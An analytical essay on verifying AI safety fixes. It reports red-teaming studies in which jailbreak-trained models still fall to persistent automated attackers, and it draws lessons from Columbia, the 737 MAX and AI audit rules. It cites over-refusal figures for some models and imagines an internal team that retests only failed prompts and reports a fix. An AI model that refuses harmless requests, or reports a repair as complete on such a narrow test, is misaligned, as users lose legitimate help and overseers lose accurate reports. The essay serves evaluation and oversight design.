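A hospital can estimate how much passing each test should raise its confidence in a repair. Suppose half of all repairs correct the underlying problem and half are crude, and that 95% of the good ones and 90% of the crude ones pass a retest on the old prompts. A pass then raises the chance that a repair is good from 50% to only 51%. If 90% of good repairs and 20% of crude ones pass a fresh test, a pass on that test raises the chance from 50% to 82%.

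### Published scores on old and fresh attacks

The experiment by Morasso and colleagues is close to this example. They trained versions of Granite, Llama and Qwen, three families of freely available models, on 300 successful attack prompts. The models refused 26% to 36% of a standard set of 400 harmful requests before the training, and 96% to 100% after it.

The researchers then used the same attack tool on the repaired models. Before the repair, the tool achieved every harmful goal against Granite. Afterward, it still achieved 34% to 76% of them, depending on the attacking model. Its success rate fell by 30 to 77 percentage points against Qwen. It barely fell against Llama, although the tool needed two to four times as many attempts.

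The refusal rate counts single requests, while the attack tool can keep trying and needs to succeed only once per goal. In one of the Granite tests, the tool averaged 433 attempts per goal after the repair, up from 85. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who made 433 attempts would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. A model can therefore have a 99% refusal rate and still nearly always lose to a persistent attacker. The paper's abstract gives the improved refusal rate but omits how often the new attacks still worked.

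A score on harmful prompts also doesn't show how often the repaired system refuses harmless requests from ordinary users. A medical chatbot that refused every question about medicines would pass the red team's test but be useless to the hospital. From the accuracy figures that Morasso and colleagues report, the repaired models seem to have refused about 3% to 6% of harmless requests. In one standard test, Microsoft's Phi-3-small refused 97% of the unsafe requests but also 26% of the safe ones, while one of Meta's Llama 3 models refused 82% of the unsafe requests and 2% of the safe ones.

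OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 likewise depended on how new the attacks were.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| Attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition | 100% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | More than 96% |
| Attacks, tasks and subject areas kept out of training | From just over 50% to 89% |

Wallace and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the last row. They made the test deliberately hard by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and saving the stronger half for testing. Some test items were also ambiguous or wrongly scored, so no model could have reached 100%. They warn that a model can quickly overfit to the attack patterns it has seen and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

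The middle row is the hardest to interpret. GPT-Red had supplied the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on, so it may have failed because GPT-5.6 had become robust or because few of its attacks were new to GPT-5.6. In the chatbot example, this corresponds to fresh prompts from the same team. GPT-Red is a strong attacker that beat human red-teamers in the competition's scenarios when both attacked an older model. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. A test by an attacker that had no part in the training would help show which explanation is right.

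*AutoRed* (2025) reports a more uneven result. Its researchers trained a Llama model on 2,000 automatically generated attacks. The model became much safer on their own harder test, and they attribute this to the test's prompts being similar in style to the training prompts. On one outside set of attacks, the success rate fell by 25%, and on another it hardly changed.

In these cases, training on a red team's findings usually helped against attacks the fixers hadn't seen, though by very different amounts. Refusal rates in the standard test didn't show the difference between Granite and Llama. Both refused nearly every request, but the same tool could still break Llama almost as often as before.

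### Keeping a test fresh

Some evaluators keep their test questions secret. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this so that developers can't train their models to fit the test. Forum AI aims to keep 65% of the questions the same from one round to the next, which allows comparisons over time, and replaces the rest. The drawback of secrecy is that nobody else can check whether the questions are fair.

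Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies cannot credibly grade themselves. Forum AI builds evaluations, so this argument suits its business. The paper also reports the accuracy of Forum AI's automatic judge. Forum AI measured that accuracy itself, although it compared the judge with labels from outside experts. By the paper's own reasoning, someone else should repeat the comparison.

A combined team could get much of the benefit of a secret test while giving up little. Before the repair, it would randomly set aside 100 of its 200 failing prompts and train the chatbot only on the others. If 2 of the 100 training prompts still failed afterwards, but 20 of the 100 set-aside prompts did, the team would know that the chatbot had partly memorised the answers. The team would have half as many prompts to train on, but it could use the set-aside prompts in a later round. An outside body could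 hold these prompts, so that the hospital would not have to trust the team's claim that the fixers never saw them.

### Whether readers discount a result from an interested party

People may believe a result more or less than it deserves. Some of the best evidence on this comes from doctors reading about drug trials. In 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment in which 269 internists each read three summaries of invented trials. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary named no funder, the US National Institutes of Health, or a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

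According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, the doctors recognised the better trials and trusted them more. But when a drug company had funded a trial, they rated it as less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They trusted trials funded by the National Institutes of Health the most. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) note in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* that the doctors marked down company-funded trials whether the methods were good or bad. If readers of AI safety reports react the same way, they could doubt a company's test of its own repair even when the test is excellent.

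Two later experiments found no clear sign of such a discount. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues gave each of 354 French family doctors a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials. The doctors' confidence was 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale when the summary disclosed both the funding and the researchers' conflicts of interest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment had enough participants to detect only a large effect, and the true drop could have been as much as 1.3 points.

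In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues gave Dutch psychiatrists one summary each of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. The psychiatrists rated its credibility 4.6 out of 10 on average when the summary reported company funding and 4.8 when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They also strongly agreed, at 8 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results, but apparently didn't apply this suspicion to the summary they read.

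The difference in design may explain the conflicting results. Kesselheim's doctors read three summaries and could notice that the funders differed, while the French and Dutch doctors read only one. So a hospital comparing two chatbots' safety reports may care more about who ran the tests than a hospital reading a single report would. This is a guess, and the experiments were about who paid for a trial, not whether the testers had also repaired the product.

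Tijdink and colleagues did find that the psychiatrists rated a trial as more credible when its result was disappointing (5.1) than when it was favourable (4.3). The chatbot's maker might similarly gain some trust by publishing the 15% next to the 2%.

### Whom the public wants to test AI

Polls show that Americans like the idea of independent testing, but several of the sponsors have an interest in the subject. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup poll conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in technology. The polling firm Verasight sponsored its own survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

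*AI Governance*, by Fathom, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists, describes a poll from spring 2026. Fathom also develops governance models for state legislatures, including one based on independent verification organisations, according to Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025). Fathom therefore promotes the kind of body that its polls show to be popular.

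| Poll | Question | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test AI systems before release? | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Fathom | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | 71% | 51% for federal agencies, 37% for elected officials | 61% |
| Verasight | Whom do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | Not offered | 30% | 14% for Anthropic |

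Companies do better than federal agencies in Fathom's poll but worse than the government in the other two, so the wording probably matters a lot. "Independent experts" is also an attractive phrase, and none of these questions mentioned who would pay the experts. People might feel differently about an auditor paid by the company.

People also seem to support the principle while knowing little about particular cases. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release, but 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to choose between the government and Anthropic. Kalkar and colleagues cite an earlier Fathom poll in which 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organisations, though few people can have encountered one.

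Other polls were about who should control AI rather than who should test it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, found that technology companies ranked fourth when Americans chose who should decide how AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" advanced systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", and the most popular named options were partnerships between several governments or between government and business.

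These polls suggest that a developer would gain public trust by letting outsiders test its fixes. They can't show that the outsiders' results would be more accurate, because accuracy depends on the outsiders' skill, time and access.

### Claims that need somebody else

A reader can try a published prompt without trusting the team that fixed the flaw, but broader claims need more evidence. The table shows how this applies to the medical chatbot.

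| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can a combined team support it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| "This flaw is fixed" | A retest on the prompts that failed | Yes, for those prompts, and more convincingly if it publishes them |
| "The score improved" | The same test before and after the repair | Yes, if it discloses whether the fixers saw the questions and how many versions they tried |
| "The repair also works on other wordings" | A fresh test | Yes, if it set the test aside before the repair, though readers will have more reason to believe it if an outsider held the questions |
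| "Patients rarely get dangerous answers" | A random sample of real conversations | Only partly: it has the conversations, but someone without a stake should mark them |
| "The chatbot withstands determined attackers" | Attacks by people or models that had no part in the repair and have time to adapt | No |
| "Few flaws remain" | Thorough searches by separate finders who use different methods and still find little | No |

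## Accident inquiries and the rules on separation

Laws that require separate checkers often follow a disaster or a scandal. The inquiries that lead to these laws can show in detail how a flaw went unfixed, because investigators can read internal emails and question the people involved. The inquiries are much weaker evidence on whether a different arrangement would have prevented the accident.

### Safety staff on the Shuttle programme's budget

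On 1 February 2003, the Space Shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and broken a hole in the left wing. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA's culture and structure had contributed to the accident as much as the foam.

The board criticised the fact that the Shuttle programme paid for most of the safety staff whose job was to advise it independently. These staff also had little capacity to run their own analyses, so the engineers they disagreed with nearly always had more information. During the flight, safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam strike but did not challenge the analysis. The board recommended that NASA headquarters fund and control the Shuttle's safety organisation. It also wanted a separate technical authority,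 with no responsibility for costs or schedules, to decide when the programme could depart from its technical requirements.

But the board also found that NASA's system safety engineers were too cut off from mainstream engineering to influence the Shuttle's design.

Control of the budget may not explain the accident. Engineers inside the programme worried about the foam and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers turned them down. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the launches with usable pictures without destroying a Shuttle, so managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. A safety officer paid by headquarters would have seen the same record and might have drawn the same conclusion.

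NASA spent the next two and a half years changing the tank and reorganising its safety staff. On the first flight afterwards, in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off. It missed the Shuttle, which landed safely, but NASA did not fly again for almost a year.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false readings from one sensor caused a new flight-control function called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane, but Boeing employees had approved much of the work on the FAA's behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first let Boeing approve 28 of the 87 certification plans. By November 2016, Boeing was approving 79 of 91.

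A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that these employees had a conflict of interest, since they represented the FAA while Boeing paid them. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that Boeing had known about serious problems. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In 2015, one of these representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. Boeing put the plane into service with that vulnerability.

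Boeing's staff had therefore found at least part of the flaw. The failure was that the information did not reach anyone outside the company who could insist on a repair. A duty to report such results to the FAA could have helped much more than a more independent search.

Other reviewers were less critical of delegation itself. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA stays sufficiently involved. But the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently. A committee advising the Transportation Department defended the delegation system in January 2020.

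The FAA's conduct also makes it hard to put all the blame on Boeing's conflict of interest. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened before it was ready. The people who made that decision did not work for Boeing. Competition from Airbus, optimistic assumptions about how fast pilots would react, and poor maintenance also played a part. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the first crash.

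The FAA was much stricter about the repair. It grounded the planes for 20 months, approved the changes itself and had its own pilots test them, while regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil did their own reviews.

### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because lawmakers suspected that the armed services were too easy on weapons they had developed themselves. No single accident prompted the decision. The director oversees tests under realistic combat conditions and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon normally can't go into full production until Congress has the director's report.

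US law also limits firms' ability to check their own work. A contractor's employees may not help run the operational test of a weapon the contractor is developing. The director generally can't hire a firm to advise on the test of a weapon it helped develop or produce.

In 1985, the defence secretary cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after it had cost about $1.8 billion and performed poorly in operational tests. Supporters of the office treat this as an early success, but the gun already had many critics in Congress and the press. The office had less effect on the F-35 fighter. It reported problems for years, but the Pentagon kept buying the aircraft under rules for early production. Lockheed Martin had built about 1,000 by the time the Pentagon approved full production in March 2024.

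In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. CNN reported that the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project, had contributed to the decision. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless.

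The claim of redundancy has some merit, since each service has its own operational testers, separate from its weapon developers. There is less evidence that the office delayed weapons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2015 that the services had significant disputes with the office over 42 of 454 programmes, about 9%. In most of the cases the auditors examined closely, the effect on cost and schedule was limited.

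The cuts did not change the office's legal duties, so about half as many people must now do much of the same work. It will take years to learn whether they miss more flaws, because soldiers will have to use the weapons first. Even then, a flawed weapon could be the result of a bad design, a weak test or a commander who ignored a good report.

### Why accidents can't give a rate

Flights that land safely don't lead to accident inquiries. NASA flew 87 successful Shuttle missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and for most of that time the programme funded much of its own safety support. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades before the 737 MAX. These arrangements may still have been dangerous, but an inquiry can't show how much more dangerous they were than the alternative.

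Suppose 150 engineering projects pay their own safety checkers and 50 have independent ones. Three of the 150 end in disaster, and so does one of the 50, so the rate is 2% in both groups. Three of the four disasters involved dependent checkers only because that arrangement is more common, but an official who reads all four inquiries may conclude that dependence is the problem.

Investigators also know the outcome when they look for causes. If they had examined the Shuttle programme after a successful flight, they would probably still have found rushed schedules, overruled engineers, and safety staff who lacked independence, but they would have had less reason to call these problems causes.

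### Independence that rises with the danger

Engineering standards require more independence between the people who build a system and those who check it where a failure would do more harm. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four levels by how much they must reduce a risk, from at least tenfold at level 1 to at least 10,000-fold at level 4. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, grades software by the worst effect its failure could have. It lists objectives for the developer to meet, such as checking that the code matches the design, and specifies which of them need an independent check.

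| | IEC 61508: minimum independence of the safety assessor | DO-178C: objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | Another person | 2 of 26 (minor effect) |
| Second | Another person or another department | 5 of 62 (major effect) |
| Third | Another department or another organisation | 18 of 69 (hazardous effect) |
| Highest | Another organisation | 30 of 71 (catastrophic effect) |

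The rows rank the grades within each standard, but grades in the same row are not necessarily equivalent. Where IEC 61508 gives two options, the more independent assessor is appropriate if the design is new or complex, or if the developers have little experience with similar systems. By that reasoning, a language model that gives medical advice should usually have the more independent assessor.

The two standards mean different things by independence. DO-178C requires only that the person who checks an item did not develop it, so a teammate can qualify. Staff who oversee quality must also have the authority to ensure that problems are corrected. The safety representatives in the Columbia meetings lacked such authority.

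A graded rule works only if the grades are right, and the developer often drafts them. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. The rating shows how a wrong assumption about pilots can make a danger seem to need less scrutiny. It didn't necessarily reduce the checks on the MCAS code, because flight-control software may have to meet a higher grade for its other functions.

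The medical chatbot would raise a similar problem, because IEC 61508 also grades by consequence and distinguishes an accident that kills one person from one that kills several. A flawed dosing timetable in one conversation endangers one patient, but the same flaw repeated to thousands of patients belongs in a higher grade. The chatbot's maker would have a reason to assess each conversation separately, since that would give a lower grade.

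### What the AI rules require

AI rules mostly have one step instead of four. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the binding AI Act. Under the code, developers whose models pose the most serious risks agree to use qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as their own. They may skip the outside evaluators if an already assessed model is similarly risky or riskier, or if they search early and can't find anyone suitable.

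Illinois's SB 315 requires the yearly audits. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California's SB 813 instead lets organisations apply to a state agency for designation as independent verifiers, but no developer has to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the White House accord of September 2026. Companies agree to set up internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems get fixed, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from everyone else and must also make sure problems get fixed.

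| Rule | Does it define independence? | Does it bar a firm from checking controls it helped to design? | Who checks the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In terms of ties to the developer | No express ban | The developer, though the EU's AI Office can run its own evaluation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" | No ban listed | Nobody specified in the summary |
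| California SB 813 | Verifiers must show independence to a state agency | No ban listed | Nobody specified in the summary |
| White House accord | No | No | An internal team, overseen by the board committee |

The Illinois and California entries follow Kalkar and colleagues' summary, which covers only the main provisions, so the laws may contain more. Illinois's phrase "financially independent" also needs interpretation. It presumably refers to ties such as shares or consulting work rather than the audit fee, because otherwise no auditor paid by a developer could qualify. If so, the auditor could still hope to be hired again.

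The accord has the clearest omissions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who may assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then issues a favourable report on them. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry requirements, but the gap she describes is real. The companies' promise, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), is only to work with "independent auditors".

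The deadlines could make this problem worse. According to Stan, each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. It has until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have its board committee meet by the same date. There is no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before there is anything definite to audit. It might naturally ask the auditor to help with the standards, and the auditor would then be assessing its own advice.

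The accord also leaves repairs mostly inside the company. An outside auditor who tests the controls again next year may notice a bad repair, but no one has promised an outside retest of each fix. The internal team could rerun only the questions that had failed and tell the board the problem was solved. A board committee of bankers and former executives would have trouble seeing why that test was inadequate.

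Bills in Congress would go further than the accord. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This protection might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it would remove one of the few penalties for a careless assessment.

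Connecticut's pilot scheme creates a different incentive by letting a company that passes verification use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. A pass is therefore worth money to the company, so it matters more that the company can't choose a lenient verifier.

### A common fund and a compulsory retest

Kalkar and colleagues have proposed a more complete separation. AI companies would pay compulsory, sliding-scale fees into a fund, and an administrator would choose and pay the evaluator for each assessment. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick its replacement.

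This resembles the Gujarat reform, in which auditors became far more honest once factories stopped choosing and paying them. Kalkar and colleagues draw instead on American institutions. For example, public companies pay compulsory fees to fund the body that oversees financial auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of new drugs since 1992.

Under their plan, once a flaw is found, the evaluator would describe it and the evidence needed to show that the company had fixed it. After the repair, the evaluator would retest the system and check whether the repair had broken anything related. Unresolved problems would stay on the record. Evaluators could not sell repairs or advice to the companies they assess, and would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

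If a company withheld evidence, the evaluator could report that it didn't have enough to reach a conclusion. Without this option, a company might prefer to hide its worst data and receive a weak pass. The option would discourage this only if customers and regulators treated "not enough evidence" as a bad result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes grading the audit instead of the auditor. Its four assurance levels run from a limited audit over a fixed period to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The hospital could use the level to judge how much confidence an audit supports, which it couldn't do if it knew only that a company had "passed". But a higher level means a deeper examination, not necessarily a more dangerous product, so lawmakers would still have to decide which systems need which level. They could follow IEC 61508 and require deeper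 audits and more independent auditors as the possible harm grows.

Most current AI laws and bills instead set a high threshold and require little below it. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The medical chatbot might harm hundreds of patients, one at a time, without coming close to that threshold. By contrast, IEC 61508 requires the assessor to be a different person from whoever did the work, even at its lowest grade.

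### Cost, scarce experts and capture

Desai worries that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers. For the largest companies, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took about half a year of one person's work. A source cited by Kalkar and colleagues puts the average gap between a leading lab's model releases at about two months, or six releases a year. If all six companies that signed the accord released models at that rate, and each release needed an assessment of that size, the work would take about 18 staff-years annually. At an assumed $500,000 per evaluator, this would cost less than $10 million a year. METR's project covered only one question, so a full assessment might cost ten times as much and still be affordable for these companies.

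Finding the evaluators would be harder. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified people that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. A strict ban on past ties would exclude many of them. Kalkar and colleagues favour a narrower rule, under which evaluators would step aside if they or their close family held shares in the company. An evaluator could still assess former colleagues, or a company where they hope to work next.

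A shortage of staff can also turn a strict legal requirement into a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would make developers submit new models to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. If the centre had enough staff to examine only four models properly in the time allowed and developers submitted ten, six would go out with an incomplete check or none. Cutting the centre's budget would therefore weaken the requirement without a change in the law, much as Hegseth's order weakened the Pentagon's test office.

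A fund with guaranteed income would offer some protection against this. Meta paid for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, through a trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta can't take that money back when it dislikes a decision, but the board depends on Meta to add more, so the company regains its influence whenever the money runs low. Compulsory fees would avoid that weakness, though a hostile government could still appoint a friendly administrator.

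*Capture*, in which a checker comes to serve the interests of those it checks, can happen without money or pressure. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology who found that many evaluators and AI company employees share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Assigning evaluators at random would do little to prevent this kind of capture if everyone on the list thought alike. A red team and an evaluator who both worry mainly about biological weapons might never ask the chatbot about painkillers.

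One of Kalkar and colleagues' suggestions would help detect the problem. Forensic laboratories sometimes slip test samples with known answers into an analyst's ordinary work, and a certification body could test AI evaluators the same way where feasible. It might give an evaluator a model with several planted flaws and count how many the evaluator reports. Pharmacists, teachers and security researchers would need to help choose the flaws, because other AI evaluators would probably overlook the same dangers when writing the test.
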